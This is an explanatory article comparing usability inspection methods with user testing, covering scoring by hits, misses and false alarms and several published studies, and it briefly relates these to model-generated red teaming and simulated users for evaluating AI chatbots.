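# What usability inspection without users misses, and what that implies for synthetic red teaming of AI

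## Testing with and without real users

Usability is how easily people can use a product to do what they came to do, and usability evaluation means finding where a design gets in their way. Software developers mainly do this either by watching people from the intended audience try the software or by having experts study the design and predict where people will run into trouble. The second method, called usability inspection, involves no typical users. According to *Inspection based evaluations* (Cockton, Woolrych and Lavery, 2007), it requires only a designed artefact and trained analysts. People who test AI systems for harmful behaviour now have a comparable choice, because a language model can write the test questions or play the customer in place of a person.

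Usability evaluation grew out of a change in who used computers. For about three decades, almost every user was a highly trained specialist, according to Cockton's *Usability Evaluation*. In the 1980s, cheap personal computers gave office workers with little or no training their own machines, but programmers kept writing software for people who knew the technical vocabulary and could solve problems on their own.

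### What counts as a usability problem

Definitions of a usability problem are broad. In *User Interface Evaluation in the Real World*, Jeffries, Miller and colleagues (1991) at Hewlett-Packard told their evaluators to report "anything that impacts ease of use", from a crash to a spelling mistake. *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces* (Nielsen and Molich, 1990) counted a design feature as a problem if it could be expected to bother some users during some reasonable use. By that definition, an expert can report a problem that nobody has had yet. *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing* (Lauesen and Musgrove, 2005) therefore separates true problems, which at least one person ran into during a test, from potential problems, which an evaluator only suspects.

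The underlying dispute, which Cockton traces back to the early days of the field, is whether usability is a property of software or of its use. An expert can judge usability by inspecting the software if it is a property of the software, but if it depends on who is using the software and what for, the expert has to imagine a user and a situation, and may imagine them wrongly.

Lauesen and Musgrove take many of their illustrations from a small booking system for hotel staff, which can show how the methods differ. The receptionist marks nights for a room on a grid and clicks a button labelled Book. The screens use the word "Stay" for a guest's visit, and the command for printing a booking confirmation is in a menu. Suppose a guest who has booked two nights asks for a third and wants a new printed confirmation.

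### Watching people think aloud

In a user test, developers recruit people like the future users and watch them do assigned tasks. In *Task-Centered User Interface Design*, a handbook for designers, Lewis and Rieman (1993) recommend that doctors test a system meant for doctors. Medical students may expose some of the big faults, but their reactions should not steer the design. They also recommend tasks that resemble whole pieces of real work. They recall a telephone banking service whose testers had thoroughly tried each function by itself, such as a balance check or a transfer, but had never tried a transfer that depended on the balance. Such combinations turned out to have big problems.

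The usual technique is thinking aloud. The observer asks participants to say what they are trying to do, what they are reading and what puzzles them, and explains that any trouble is the system's fault. After that the observer says as little as possible, using prompts such as "Keep talking." The observer avoids questions such as "Why did you do that?" because people will make up an answer to almost any question, and a question about one feature of the screen draws their attention to it. The observer helps only if the participant would otherwise be stuck or quit, and notes any help given. Afterwards the observer lists every difficulty, with a guess at its cause where the record supports one.

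Participants talk during the test so that designers can learn the causes of problems. A log of clicks may show that nobody used a certain command, but not whether people failed to find it or saw no need for it. In a test of a system for law offices, participants read the word "parameter" as "perimeter". This showed the designers that they had used a word outside their users' vocabulary, which they would hardly have learned from counting mistakes.

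In the hotel system, one user who wanted to extend a booking marked the entire period, including the nights already booked, and clicked Book. The system displayed a message that the room was not free for the entire period and that the user should choose another. This was bewildering because the guest's own booking was blocking the room. The report of a think-aloud test would list the difficulty alongside the user's words.

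### Heuristic evaluation

Heuristic evaluation replaces the participants with evaluators who compare the interface with a short list of general design principles. Existing collections of guidelines had roughly a thousand rules, and developers found them intimidating. Nielsen and Molich reduced them to nine: keep the dialogue simple and natural, speak the user's language, spare the user's memory, be consistent, give feedback, mark exits clearly, offer shortcuts, write good error messages, and prevent errors.

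Each evaluator goes through the design alone and writes down every suspected problem, and someone then merges the lists. Lewis and Rieman explain that evaluators work separately because no single evaluator finds everything and different evaluators tend to find different problems. Evaluators may follow a task, but the method does not require one, so they can also catch inconsistencies between parts of a system that no single task would bring together.

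An evaluator inspecting the hotel system might list several faults. Hotel staff do not call a visit a "Stay", so the term breaks the rule about speaking the user's language. The print command is out of sequence with the fields the receptionist has just filled in, which breaks the rule about natural dialogue. The message about the unavailable room is formally correct but useless, and the grid should not have let anyone select nights that were already taken. Lauesen and Musgrove match these faults to these rules themselves, but they did so knowing what had happened to users, which is much easier than predicting it. For example, most users did not know the term "Stay", but they soon guessed what it meant and praised the idea behind it once they understood. Hotel staff had no word of their own for it. An evaluator could have foreseen from the screen alone that the term would be unfamiliar, but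 the other findings came from users.

### Cognitive walkthrough

A cognitive walkthrough is narrower and more methodical. It starts from a theory of how people learn a system by exploring it, which Rieman, Franzke and Redmiles (1995), in *Usability Evaluation with the Cognitive Walkthrough*, summarise in four steps. The user sets a goal, searches the interface for available actions, picks the one that seems likeliest to help, and checks the system's response for signs of progress. Before they begin, the analysts need a description of the users and what they know, a specific task, and a complete list of the correct actions for that task. They then take the actions one at a time and try to tell a believable story about why this user would choose each. Lewis and Rieman suggest testing the story with four questions, which in shortened form are:

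1. Will users be trying to bring about this effect?
2. Will they see the control?
3. Will they recognise that the control does what they want?
4. Will they understand the response well enough to go on?

Where the story breaks down, the analysts record a problem, pretend that someone has fixed it, and move to the next action.

Suppose the correct way to extend the booking is to mark only the extra night, click Book, open the menu and print. The story fails at the first action, because a receptionist probably thinks of the visit as one three-night stay and has no evident reason to mark the third night alone. Clicking Book raises no difficulty. Opening the menu fails on the second question if the menu is somewhere the receptionist has no reason to look. The analysts would report the two actions, the question each one failed, and why.

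However, the analysts might never reach the misleading error message, because it appears only after a wrong move and a walkthrough follows the correct path. The walkthrough's purpose is to establish where users may go wrong, and what happens to them next is secondary. The analysts also will not examine a control that none of their chosen tasks requires.

Lewis and Rieman warn beginners that a walkthrough does not test real users. They do see an advantage in imagining users, because an analyst can consider whole classes of people, while a single test session involves only one person. They say the best walkthroughs come from designers who have worked closely with real users and can picture them in their surroundings. In their example of an office photocopier, the analyst has to know that the user is sitting at a desk and cannot see a power switch on the back of the machine, details that a written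 description of the task would probably leave out.

### Why inspection spread

Both methods were presented to researchers at the same conference, CHI '90, and the case for them was largely practical. Nielsen and Molich cited a survey in which only 6% of Danish companies developing software used thinking aloud, and none used any other empirical or formal evaluation method. Developers lacked the time, expertise, inclination or habit, so for most of them the realistic alternative to an inspection was no systematic evaluation.

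Inspection required no participants or laboratory, and in his 1995 keynote paper, *Getting Usability Used*, Nielsen estimated that people could start using the simpler methods after a few hours of training. Jeffries and colleagues complained that advice from conventional evaluations often came too late for substantial changes, but an inspector can begin earlier, with a specification. In one of Nielsen and Molich's exercises, the whole design fitted on a single page, which a Danish computer magazine printed for its readers to evaluate.

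Lewis and Rieman also pointed out that a popular program may have thousands of users, while its makers may test it with only a few dozen people before releasing a trial version. Such a test cannot expose difficulties that those people happen not to have, or those that come only with longer experience. Lewis and Rieman thought an evaluation without users could catch some of these difficulties, but they were clear that it would not catch them all. They wanted developers to evaluate programs both with and without users.

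By 1994 a usability manager at Microsoft listed heuristic evaluation among the main recent changes in the company's practice. Nielsen surveyed people seven to eight months after they took a course on inspection. Of the 42 who replied, 55% had run user tests since the course, half had used heuristic evaluation, and 19% had used cognitive walkthrough, which some complained took too much time or skill. When they explained their choices, they mentioned the quality of the information most often, ahead of cost, and they rated user testing highest on quality. Their employers had sent them to an international conference to learn about inspection, so the figures probably overstate its use in the industry at large. The survey still suggests that inspection methods caught on because they were affordable, and that even the people who used them thought user testing was better.

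Inspection also saved less time than its reputation implied. Lauesen and Musgrove put a minimal user test, with three participants and two developers, at 11 working hours including the report. They put a minimal heuristic evaluation of about eight screens, with two evaluators, at 11.5 hours. The user test figure excludes the time needed to fill a mock-up with realistic data and find participants, though suitable evaluators can be hard to find too. User tests can also be run before a system is built. The observer shows the participant drawings of the screens and holds up the next one when the participant says what they would press.

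### Red teaming and simulated users

Red teaming comes from security work, where a team plays the attacker against its own organisation to find weaknesses before real attackers do. In AI, it means deliberately probing a system for harmful or unsafe behaviour. Human red teamers write the messages themselves and read the replies. For example, a hotel employee might spend an afternoon trying to get the hotel's website chatbot to promise a refund that the hotel does not give.

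Complaints about manual red teaming resemble the old ones about user tests. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes it as slow, costly, dependent on skilled people and hard to repeat as often as systems change. These drawbacks explain the appeal of model-generated red teaming, in which a language model writes the probes. Typically, the testers first draw up a list of harms, which can be long. S-Eval, one benchmark in the review, sorts safety risks into eight dimensions with more than a hundred subdivisions. An attacker model then writes messages meant to bring about each harm, the target (the system under test) replies, and a judge model labels each reply acceptable or not.

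For the hotel's chatbot, one entry on the list might be false statements about cancellation terms. The attacker model writes 200 questions about this, such as "My flight was cancelled, so I get my money back, don't I?", and the judge model compares each answer with the hotel's actual terms. If it marks six answers as wrong, the attack success rate, the standard measure in this field, is 6 divided by 200, or 3%. Srivastava and colleagues caution that the rate can change from one session to the next, and that it means little unless the probes suit the application, such as banking questions for a bank's chatbot. The judge can also pass a bad answer or flag a good one. Because the 3% is a share of the probes, it doesn't measure how often guests would receive a wrong answer, which depends on what they ask.

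A simulated user is a language model instructed to act as a person using the system. The instructions usually describe the person and an ordinary goal, and don't include an attack. For the hotel chatbot, they might describe a retired teacher who walks with a stick, wants two nights in May, and will mention the stick only if stairs come up. The model exchanges messages with the chatbot until it has a booking or reaches the point at which it was instructed to give up, and then the testers or another model review the transcript. They might find that the chatbot confirmed a third-floor room without mentioning that the hotel has no lift. Synthetic red teaming includes the use of either simulated users or model-written probes to look for harms.

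Synthetic red teaming resembles the older inspection methods. Nielsen described the cognitive walkthrough as a way to simulate a user's problem-solving at each step, and a machine-simulated user can do something similar thousands of times. A list of harms, like a list of heuristics, directs attention to the kinds of problems its writers thought of. These similarities do not show that the methods fail in the same ways.

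Every test run without real users raises the question of how much it finds of what users will experience. This share is the test's coverage, and it is meaningful only when someone specifies whose experience counts and over what period, such as a hotel's receptionists in their first week or everyone who writes to its chatbot in a year. Coverage can't be calculated from an evaluator's list or an attack success rate alone. It also requires a separate record of the problems real users had, which can be compared with the predictions to identify hits and false alarms and count the misses.

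## How predictions are scored against real users

In *Sale Must End*, Cockton and Woolrych (2002) define three outcomes of comparing the inspectors' list of problems with the users' list. A hit is a problem on both lists. A miss is only on the users' list, and a false alarm is only on the inspectors' list.

In the hotel booking system, many users could not find the menu for printing a confirmation, so an inspector who predicted this would score a hit. An inspector who overlooked the misleading message about the unavailable room would score a miss. Predicting that the word "Stay" would leave receptionists stuck would be a false alarm, since most users soon guessed what it meant.

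Researchers turn these counts into three measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- Thoroughness = hits / (hits + misses). This is the share of users' problems that the inspectors predicted.
- Validity = hits / (hits + false alarms). This is the share of the inspectors' predictions that came true.
- Effectiveness = thoroughness × validity.

Andre (2000), in *Determining the Effectiveness of the Usability Problem Inspector*, gives the example of a method that reports 30 problems, 10 of them real, in a system that has 20 real problems. Thoroughness is 10/20, or 0.50, and validity is 10/30, or 0.33, so effectiveness, the product of the two, is 0.17. Developers who relied on this method would leave half the real problems in place, and two-thirds of the reports they followed up would be false.

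Andre compares thoroughness and validity to recall and precision, the usual measures for document searches. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that a search returns, and precision is the share of the returned documents that are relevant. An inspector could achieve high thoroughness by reporting every feature of every screen, and would probably achieve high validity by reporting only one glaring fault. Andre expects a trade-off between the two, because a more sensitive method reports more real problems and more false ones. Multiplying thoroughness by validity gives a low score if either is low.

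However, multiplying thoroughness by validity hides which one is low. An inspection with a thoroughness of 0.9 and a validity of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.18, and 80% of the problems it predicts are false alarms. If the two figures are swapped, effectiveness is still 0.18, but the inspection misses 80% of users' problems. Which is worse depends on the software being inspected. Cockton and Woolrych observe that people who have bought a program will mostly struggle on with it, whereas customers of an online shop can leave, so missed problems may put the shop out of business.

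The measures also give a small annoyance the same weight as a complete obstacle. Andre proposes giving every problem a severity score and calculating thoroughness as the found problems' share of the total severity of all real problems. If a system has one problem of severity 3 and three of severity 1, an inspector who finds only the severe one has an ordinary thoroughness of 0.25 and a weighted thoroughness of 0.50. But severity has no objective scale, so the weights are a matter of judgement.

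### Scoring an inspection of a shopping website

In *Applying User Testing Data to UEM Performance Metrics*, Chattratichart and Brodie (2004) tested whether heuristic evaluation improves when evaluators also receive a list of problem areas common in similar products. They called this variant HE-Plus and compared it with standard heuristic evaluation on the website of Meadow Hall, a shopping centre. Ten master's students, five per method, each had 90 minutes to explore the site and write down problems.

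Chattratichart and Brodie recorded users' problems in two experiments, one with 14 participants and one with 12. The participants were also master's students, and they all did the same tasks on the site. Chattratichart and Brodie looked for problems in the completion times and wrong answers on 18 tasks, and added others from interviews and observation.

The group using ordinary heuristic evaluation listed 50 problems. Chattratichart and Brodie separately removed entries that were not usability problems and sorted the rest into categories, then settled their disagreements. This left 38 categories of predicted problem. They sorted the users' problems the same way and got 17 categories. Comparing the two sets, they reported a thoroughness of 0.65, a validity of 0.28 and an effectiveness of 0.18.

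The paper does not give the number of hits, but it can be inferred from the published scores. Eleven hits would give a thoroughness of 11/17 (0.65), a validity of 11/38 (0.29) and an effectiveness of 0.19, all within 0.01 of the published figures. If there were 11 hits, the evaluators missed six of the 17 categories and raised 27 false alarms.

HE-Plus scored higher on thoroughness (0.76), validity (0.39) and effectiveness (0.30), but the evidence that it is a better method is thin. The differences between individual evaluators' scores on validity and effectiveness were not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.086 and 0.072). The printed validity also seems inconsistent with the 30 categories that the HE-Plus group predicted. Thirteen hits would match the thoroughness score, but 13/30 would give a validity of 0.43. The study is more useful as a demonstration of how to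 calculate the scores than as evidence for HE-Plus.

Scores also depend heavily on how predictions are matched to the problems users have. Matching by category makes hits easier to get. For example, a user's failure to find the opening hours and an evaluator's dislike of a link on another page might both be filed under "unclear navigation" and count as a match. Matching individual problems is stricter, but someone has to decide when two descriptions refer to the same problem. Andre notes that two observers often describe one problem in very different words. Hvannberg, Law and Lárusdóttir (2007) point out in *Heuristic evaluation* that predictions also tend to name a cause in the design, while reports from user tests often describe an effect on the user. In the hotel system, an inspector might write that the grid lets people select nights that are already taken, while an observer might write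 that a message bewildered a user trying to extend a booking. A researcher has to recognise that both describe the same problem.

Hvannberg and her co-authors compared every prediction with every user problem, then repeated the comparison starting from the user problems. They found it tedious. Researchers also have to remove duplicates before they count anything, and *Damaged Merchandise* (Gray and Salzman, 1998) criticised comparisons that neglected this.

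### What a user test leaves out

All of these scores treat the users' list as complete. Andre defines a real problem as one that users will encounter in their actual work and will affect their performance, productivity or satisfaction. Researchers have to use a substitute for the full list of such problems, because compiling it would require releasing the system and collecting data on every user, which is nearly impossible for the systems they study.

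Woolrych, Cockton and Hindmarch (2004), in *Falsification testing for usability inspection method assessment*, mention several possible sources of evidence for checking predictions, including helpdesk records, software logs, diaries, interviews and observation of people at work. Most researchers use a laboratory user test. Andre also considers planting known faults in a system. Researchers then know what there is to find, at least if the system had no other faults, but the result depends on how skilfully they chose the faults, and invented faults are seldom as varied or surprising as real ones.

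Another shortcut is to pool everything reported by the methods being compared and treat that list as the real problems. This makes validity meaningless, because every prediction is on the list, so no method can raise a false alarm and each one gets a validity of 1.

A laboratory test avoids this circularity, but it misses problems too. If each participant has a probability p of encountering a problem, a test with n participants will expose it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Five participants will expose a problem 83% of the time if p is 0.30, but only 58% of the time if p is 0.16, the average in a study of office software that Andre cites. At 0.15, researchers would need 19 participants to reach 95%. Even these figures may be too favourable, because researchers usually estimate p from problems that at least one participant had, so the problems the test missed don't lower the average.

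Adding participants will not reveal a problem if the tasks never take them to the faulty part of the system, or if the test leaves out the kind of user who would have trouble. Lauesen and Musgrove give an example from the hotel system, which lacked keyboard shortcuts in a few places where experienced staff would want them. They had not tested it with experienced users, so the problem could not appear. An inspector who reported the missing shortcuts would have been right, but a researcher scoring the report against that test would have marked it as a false alarm.

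For these reasons, *Is the notion of validity valid in HCI practice?* argues that the three measures make sense in research comparing methods but that nobody can calculate them in an actual usability study. A team evaluating its own product has no complete list of users' problems to compare with its predictions, and would have little need for the inspection if it did.

### Correcting for an incomplete test

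Chattratichart and Brodie worked out how far an incomplete user test distorts the effectiveness score. Let R be the number of real problems in the system, U the number the user test found, and P the number of predictions. H is the number of hits, and F is the number of correct predictions the test failed to confirm. Assume for now that everything the user test found is real. The test's validity is then 1, and its effectiveness, E, is U/R.

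The researchers see only the confirmed predictions, so they calculate:

Calculated effectiveness = (H/U) × (H/P)

If they knew about the unconfirmed ones and about all the real problems, they would calculate:

True effectiveness = ((H + F)/R) × ((H + F)/P)

Dividing the true figure by the calculated one removes P and leaves (U/R) × ((H + F)/H)². This is the published correction:

True effectiveness / calculated effectiveness = E(1 + F/H)²

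In Chattratichart and Brodie's example, a user test with an effectiveness of 0.8 failed to confirm one fifth of the correct predictions. F is then a quarter of H, and the inspection's actual effectiveness was 0.8 × 1.25², or 1.25, times its score. If the same numbers applied to the heuristic evaluation of the Meadow Hall site, its effectiveness would be about 0.23 instead of 0.18.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose a system has 100 real problems and a user test finds 80 of them. Inspectors make 200 predictions, and the test confirms 40. The calculated thoroughness is 40/80, or 0.50, the validity is 40/200, or 0.20, and the effectiveness is 0.10. The true figures depend on how many of the other 20 problems the inspectors also predicted.

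| Correct predictions the test did not confirm | True thoroughness | True validity | True effectiveness | True / calculated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 1.80 |

If the inspectors predicted none of the 20, the inspection's thoroughness score is too high. This could happen if the inspectors and the people who designed the test both concentrated on the main screens, or both thought only about first-time users. Both would then miss the same problems, and the agreement between their lists would look like success. An incomplete test can therefore make thoroughness look too high or too low, but it can only make validity look too low, as long as everything the test found is real.

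In practice nobody knows E or F. Chattratichart and Brodie also note that different evaluators report different problems, so no evaluation, including a user test, is likely to reveal every problem. They recommend using the scores only to compare methods, not as absolute values. But their formula suggests that comparisons can also mislead. Two methods scored against the same test share the same E, but F/H may differ between them. If one method is especially good at anticipating what experienced users need, a test with beginners will leave more of its correct predictions unconfirmed and lower its score more.

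A user test may also report problems that aren't real. *Dogmas in the assessment of usability evaluation methods* lists the belief that usability problems are real among seven dogmas in the field. Observers have to decide whether a participant's hesitation counts as a problem, and they may disagree. In *Complementarity and Convergence of Heuristic Evaluation and Usability Test*, Law and Hvannberg compared the two methods on a website for exchanging teaching materials and could not establish whether the reported problems led to failures in real use. If a user test lists a problem that doesn't affect anyone's work, a prediction that matches it is scored as a hit even though it is incorrect.

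### Testing the predictions directly

Some defenders of inspection go so far as to say that false alarms do not exist. In their view every predicted problem is real, and research has simply failed to bring some of them out. Woolrych and colleagues object that every inspection method would then have a perfect validity of 1. They accept that researchers often misclassify predictions, and they identify four sources of error:

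1. **Incorrect extraction.** Researchers misread what happened in the user test. They may record a problem that nobody had, which can turn a false alarm into a hit, or describe a real one so badly that a correct prediction no longer matches it.
2. **Incomplete coverage.** The user test never exposes a real problem, so a correct prediction of it counts as a false alarm.
3. **Merging error.** While combining several inspectors' lists, researchers fold a correct prediction into a different one. The problem it described then looks like a miss.
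4. **No evidence of elimination.** Inspectors think of a possible problem and dismiss it, but leave no record of having done so. Researchers then cannot distinguish a problem the inspectors never noticed from one they noticed and wrongly dismissed.

A structured procedure for analysing the test sessions can reduce extraction errors. For merging and elimination, *Reconditioned Merchandise* (Cockton, Woolrych and Hindmarch, 2004) describes a longer report form that the same three researchers developed. It asks inspectors to record the problems they dismissed as well as those they kept, with reasons. One group inspecting a local transport website considered whether providing the same links as both logos and text was a fault. They decided that this would help different kinds of users and correctly dropped it. An ordinary report would not have recorded that decision.

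The researchers use falsification testing to address incomplete coverage. They merge the predictions into one list, work out what difficulty users should have if each prediction is correct, and write tasks that should expose it. If participants have that difficulty, the prediction is a hit. If they use the feature without trouble, the researchers can mark the prediction as a false alarm with more confidence, because the participants had the opportunity to go wrong.

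Woolrych and colleagues illustrate this with 12 predictions from a heuristic evaluation of the drawing tools in PowerPoint 4.0. One was that users would struggle because a shape with no fill looks the same as one filled with white but has to be selected and moved differently. In the test, participants had to copy a sketch for a presentation, which meant drawing a square around several objects, setting it to "no fill" so that the objects stayed visible, and then moving it. One task can often test several predictions. For longer lists, the researchers wrote the predictions on cards and grouped those that the same tasks could cover.

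This method still leaves gaps. The researchers wrote no dedicated task for three of the 12 predictions and relied on any difficulty showing up during other tasks. One of these predictions was that error messages stay on the screen for only five seconds. A participant who made no mistakes would never see such a message, so the test might not check that prediction. Real problems can also be missed because there are few participants. If a problem affects one user in 20, there is a 60% chance that none of ten participants will have it, even if they all use the feature. The researchers would then count a real problem as a false alarm.

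Falsification tests can also produce too many hits. The PowerPoint instructions told participants not to change any colours until they had drawn and positioned every object. This ensured that they had to go back and use the toolbar, but people working on their own slides might choose an easier order. A falsification test can show that users have trouble with a feature when told to use it, but not how often they would use it otherwise. Woolrych and colleagues tried to limit this risk by fitting the tasks into a plausible piece of work.

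Researchers who cannot test every prediction can at least report a range for validity. In a later inspection of the transport website, Cockton and his co-authors did not test the new predictions. They calculated a validity of 48% if all of these were false alarms and 63% if none were.

### Why the same test cannot measure thoroughness

Falsification testing gives a better estimate of validity because the researchers choose tasks to test the predictions. It gives a poor estimate of thoroughness for the same reason, since participants spend their time on features that the inspectors already suspected and have little freedom to explore others. If the inspectors of the hotel system never looked at group bookings, no prediction would mention them, no task would involve them, and the test would record no misses there, however badly that part of the system worked.

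For thoroughness, Woolrych and colleagues recommend asymptotic testing as a complementary method. Researchers keep adding participants until the number of known problems levels off, then take that number as an estimate of the total. Andre considers this a good but expensive way to build the users' list. The tests also have to include suitable tasks, because the number can level off while a whole area of the system remains untested.

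Hvannberg and colleagues applied falsification testing to EducaNext, a website where educators share teaching materials. Twenty evaluators, nearly all of them final-year computer science students, produced 85 distinct predictions. A usability specialist wrote eight tasks to test them, and a second specialist found that the tasks didn't cover them all. The two then added five of the missing predictions to the tasks and left out eight that they considered trivial or too dependent on circumstances, such as which document a user retrieved. Some predicted problems could not be reproduced from their descriptions.

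Ten university staff did the tasks and had 58 distinct problems. The evaluators had predicted 32 of these, and their other 53 predictions counted as false alarms. Validity was therefore 32/85 (0.38), thoroughness was 32/58 (0.55), and effectiveness was 0.21. The validity figure is fairly robust, although up to eight of the false alarms may be predictions that the specialists left out of the tasks. If all eight were correct, validity would rise to 0.47.

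The thoroughness figure is probably too high, since the tasks directed participants towards the predicted problems. Even so, participants had 26 problems that none of the 20 evaluators had predicted. The test also probably did not find every problem on the site, because 24 of the 58 it found affected only one participant each.

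## How well heuristic evaluation predicts user problems

The EducaNext evaluators, nearly all of them students, missed 45% of users' problems. Professionals might miss fewer. Researchers have compared heuristic evaluation with user tests since the early 1990s, often using professional inspectors. They disagree about which method finds more problems, but their results are closer on how many of the users' problems inspectors miss.

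### Three early experiments

In 1991 Jeffries and colleagues compared four evaluation methods on HP-VUE, Hewlett-Packard's visual interface for the UNIX operating system. Four interface specialists had two weeks to inspect a pre-release version alongside their other work. For the user test, a human factors professional observed six people who used PCs regularly but did not know UNIX. They spent about three hours learning the product and two hours on ten tasks. Teams of software engineers used the other two methods, a cognitive walkthrough and a check against 62 guidelines.

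The researchers discarded irrelevant reports and removed duplicates within each group, which left 206 problems. Of these, 105 came from the specialists and 31 from the user test. Seven people then rated how severe each problem was. The most severe third included 28 of the specialists' problems and 18 from the user test, while the least severe third included 52 from the specialists and two from the user test. The specialists' inspection took 35 hours of work, and the user test took 199. Jeffries and colleagues concluded that heuristic evaluation produced the best results of the four methods.

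These figures do not show how well the specialists predicted users' problems, because the paper does not match problems across groups. The specialists' 105 problems might include nearly all 31 from the user test or hardly any. GroupLab's *Heuristic evaluation and other evaluation techniques*, a summary from the University of Calgary, puts the overlap between any two of the methods at 10 to 15%, but the original paper does not give that figure. The severity ratings are also open to doubt, because the raters could recognise reports from the user test by phrases such as "users had trouble".

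The user test exposed one fault that would have been very hard to foresee. A participant accidentally deleted their home directory, which in that version of the software made it impossible to log in again. Jeffries and colleagues could not imagine a guideline that would reveal this fault and also apply to other products.

At IBM, Karat, Campbell and Fiegel (1992) got the opposite result in a better-controlled experiment. They randomly assigned 48 users, developers and interface specialists to user tests, individual inspection or inspection in pairs. In each condition, six individuals or pairs worked on each of two office systems that combined text, spreadsheets and graphics. Participants explored the system freely and then worked through nine scenarios, all within three hours. Karat and colleagues called the inspections walkthroughs, but the inspectors used 12 guidelines, eight of them from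 Nielsen's heuristics, so the method was closer to heuristic evaluation than to a cognitive walkthrough.

User tests found the most problems on both systems. Desurvire, in *What is gained and lost when using methods other than empirical testing*, reports that they found four to five times as many as inspection did. User tests alone found 21 of the problem areas that Karat and colleagues classed as significant, while inspectors alone found three. User testing also took no more time per problem than inspection.

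About a third of the significant problems turned up in all three conditions. Another 24 were found only by inspectors or only by users, so the shared problems can make up a third of the total only if there were at least 12. The inspectors' thoroughness would then be at least 12/33, or 0.36, and their validity at least 12/15, or 0.80. The validity is probably so high because the count leaves out minor problems and because inspectors and users worked through the same scenarios.

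The two companies' results may differ because their inspectors had different levels of expertise and amounts of time. Hewlett-Packard used experienced specialists who had two weeks, whereas IBM used mixed groups, including ordinary users, who had three hours. GroupLab lists both factors as possible explanations, along with differences in procedure and analysis.

The third experiment, by Desurvire, Kondziela and Atwood (1992), compared inspectors' predictions with the problems that 18 users had with a prototype. The inspectors, in groups of three, were interface experts, software engineers or people with neither background. They worked from paper flow charts of six tasks. Desurvire and her co-authors reported that inspection predicted at best 44% of the problems seen in the laboratory. The inspectors never used the prototype, and a result from a group of three depends heavily on who is in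 it.

### Matching the two lists

In *A Comparison of User Testing and Heuristic Evaluation Methods*, Maguire and Isherwood (2019) repeated this kind of comparison on two newer systems, an online shop and an airline's booking site. Sixteen people with some background in usability or interface design explored the sites freely using Nielsen's heuristics. Another 16, all regular computer users without that background, attempted assigned tasks while an assessor noted the difficulties they mentioned or visibly had.

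The evaluators made 298 reports, which covered 166 distinct problems. The user test produced 227 reports but only 36 distinct problems, because users kept running into the same ones. Of all the distinct problems, 81% appeared only in the evaluation, 10% only in the user test, and 9% in both. These percentages imply a total of about 185 problems, with 17 found by both methods. Thoroughness was therefore about 17/36, or 0.47, and validity was 17/166, or 0.10.

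Nine out of ten predictions matched no problem that users had. Many of these may concern pages that no user opened, since the users had to follow their tasks while the evaluators could look anywhere on the sites, so they aren't necessarily false alarms. The 19 problems that the evaluators missed are harder to explain this way, because the evaluators could visit every page the users did.

Maguire and Isherwood also summarise earlier comparisons. In one on shopping websites by Hasan, Morris and Probets (2012), heuristic evaluation alone found 72% of the problems, user tests alone found 10%, and both methods found the remaining 18%. Thoroughness was therefore higher, at 0.64, but validity was again low, at 0.20. In a comparison on four dental record systems, heuristic evaluation found an average of 50% of the problems that users had.

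Bailey, Allan and Raiello (1992) tested whether the extra predictions matter by fixing everything the evaluators complained about and seeing whether users did better. Gray and Salzman describe the experiment, which used MANTEL, a small system that Molich and Nielsen had devised. Each of five groups of five users tried a different version. The first group had the original, and the last had a redesign that fixed all 29 problems from a heuristic evaluation. The three versions in between added fixes only for problems seen in the preceding user test, first two, then two more, then one more.

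Users' performance improved after the first two fixes, but no later version did any better, including the one with all 29 fixes. Bailey and his co-authors repeated the experiment with a graphical interface, for which heuristic evaluation had predicted 43 problems, and found the same pattern. However, they measured only the total time users took. A confusing label might annoy people without slowing them down much, and groups of five are too small to reveal a modest gain in speed. The experiments suggest that most of the predicted problems slowed users down only a little, but they do not show that the problems didn't exist.

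Bailey later pooled three other studies in a newsletter for Human Factors International, a usability consultancy. He reported 36% hits, 21% misses and 43% false alarms. These percentages add up to 100 because they are shares of all the problems that anyone predicted or had, so they need converting before they can be compared with the scores above:

- Thoroughness = 36 / (36 + 21) = 0.63, so the evaluators missed 37% of users' problems.
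- Validity = 36 / (36 + 43) = 0.46, so 54% of their predictions were false alarms.

Bailey gives the 54% correctly, but he understates the misses by nearly half when he writes that evaluators missed about 21% of the problems users had. He also says that evaluators tend to raise more false alarms and miss more problems than they have hits. There were 1.2 false alarms but only about 0.6 misses for every hit, so his claim is true only if it means that false alarms and misses together outnumber hits.

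The pooled figures are a rough guide at best. The newsletter does not report how many problems each study contributed or how Bailey weighted them. Judging by their titles, two of the studies also seem to be about something other than ordinary heuristic evaluation. One is about predicting difficulties with a coffeemaker from design models, and the other is about learning to predict human error.

### Seventeen teams on one hotel website

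The strongest evidence in favour of inspection comes from CUE-4, an experiment that Rolf Molich and Robin Jeffries organised for a workshop in 2003. Seventeen leading professional teams evaluated the website of the Hotel Pennsylvania in New York, which guests had been using to book rooms for about a year. Eight teams inspected the site and nine ran user tests. Each team chose its own way of working and could report at most 50 problems.

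Musgrove, Lauesen's master's student, sorted about 600 reports into 145 distinct problems. For example, guests had trouble comparing a room's promotional price with its normal price because the site showed them on different screens. Four inspection teams and six user-test teams reported this problem. Both groups reported 72 of the problems, while 34 came only from inspection and 39 only from user tests. Inspection therefore found 72 of the 111 problems found in user tests, a thoroughness of 0.65, and 72 of the 106 problems it reported also appeared in user tests, a validity of 0.68. Effectiveness, the product of the two, was 0.44, about twice the EducaNext figure.

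Lauesen and Musgrove then asked whether the 73 problems reported by only one group showed a difference between the methods. Of these, 54 were each reported by only one of the 17 teams. Such a problem has to count as either a miss or a false alarm, even if the two methods are equally good.

Their statistical test starts from the assumption that inspection teams and user-test teams are equally likely to find any given problem. Suppose five teams reported a problem. If the assumption is correct, this is like dropping five balls at random into 17 bowls, with room for one ball in each. Nine of the bowls belong to user-test teams and eight to inspection teams. If k teams reported the problem, the probability that exactly x of them were user-test teams is

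P(x) = C(9, x) × C(8, k − x) / C(17, k)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution. One of the problems had reports from four user-test teams and one inspection team, which looks like a point in favour of user testing. The probability of that split is 126 × 8 / 6,188, or 16.3%, so it could easily be chance. All five reports would come from user-test teams only 2% of the time.

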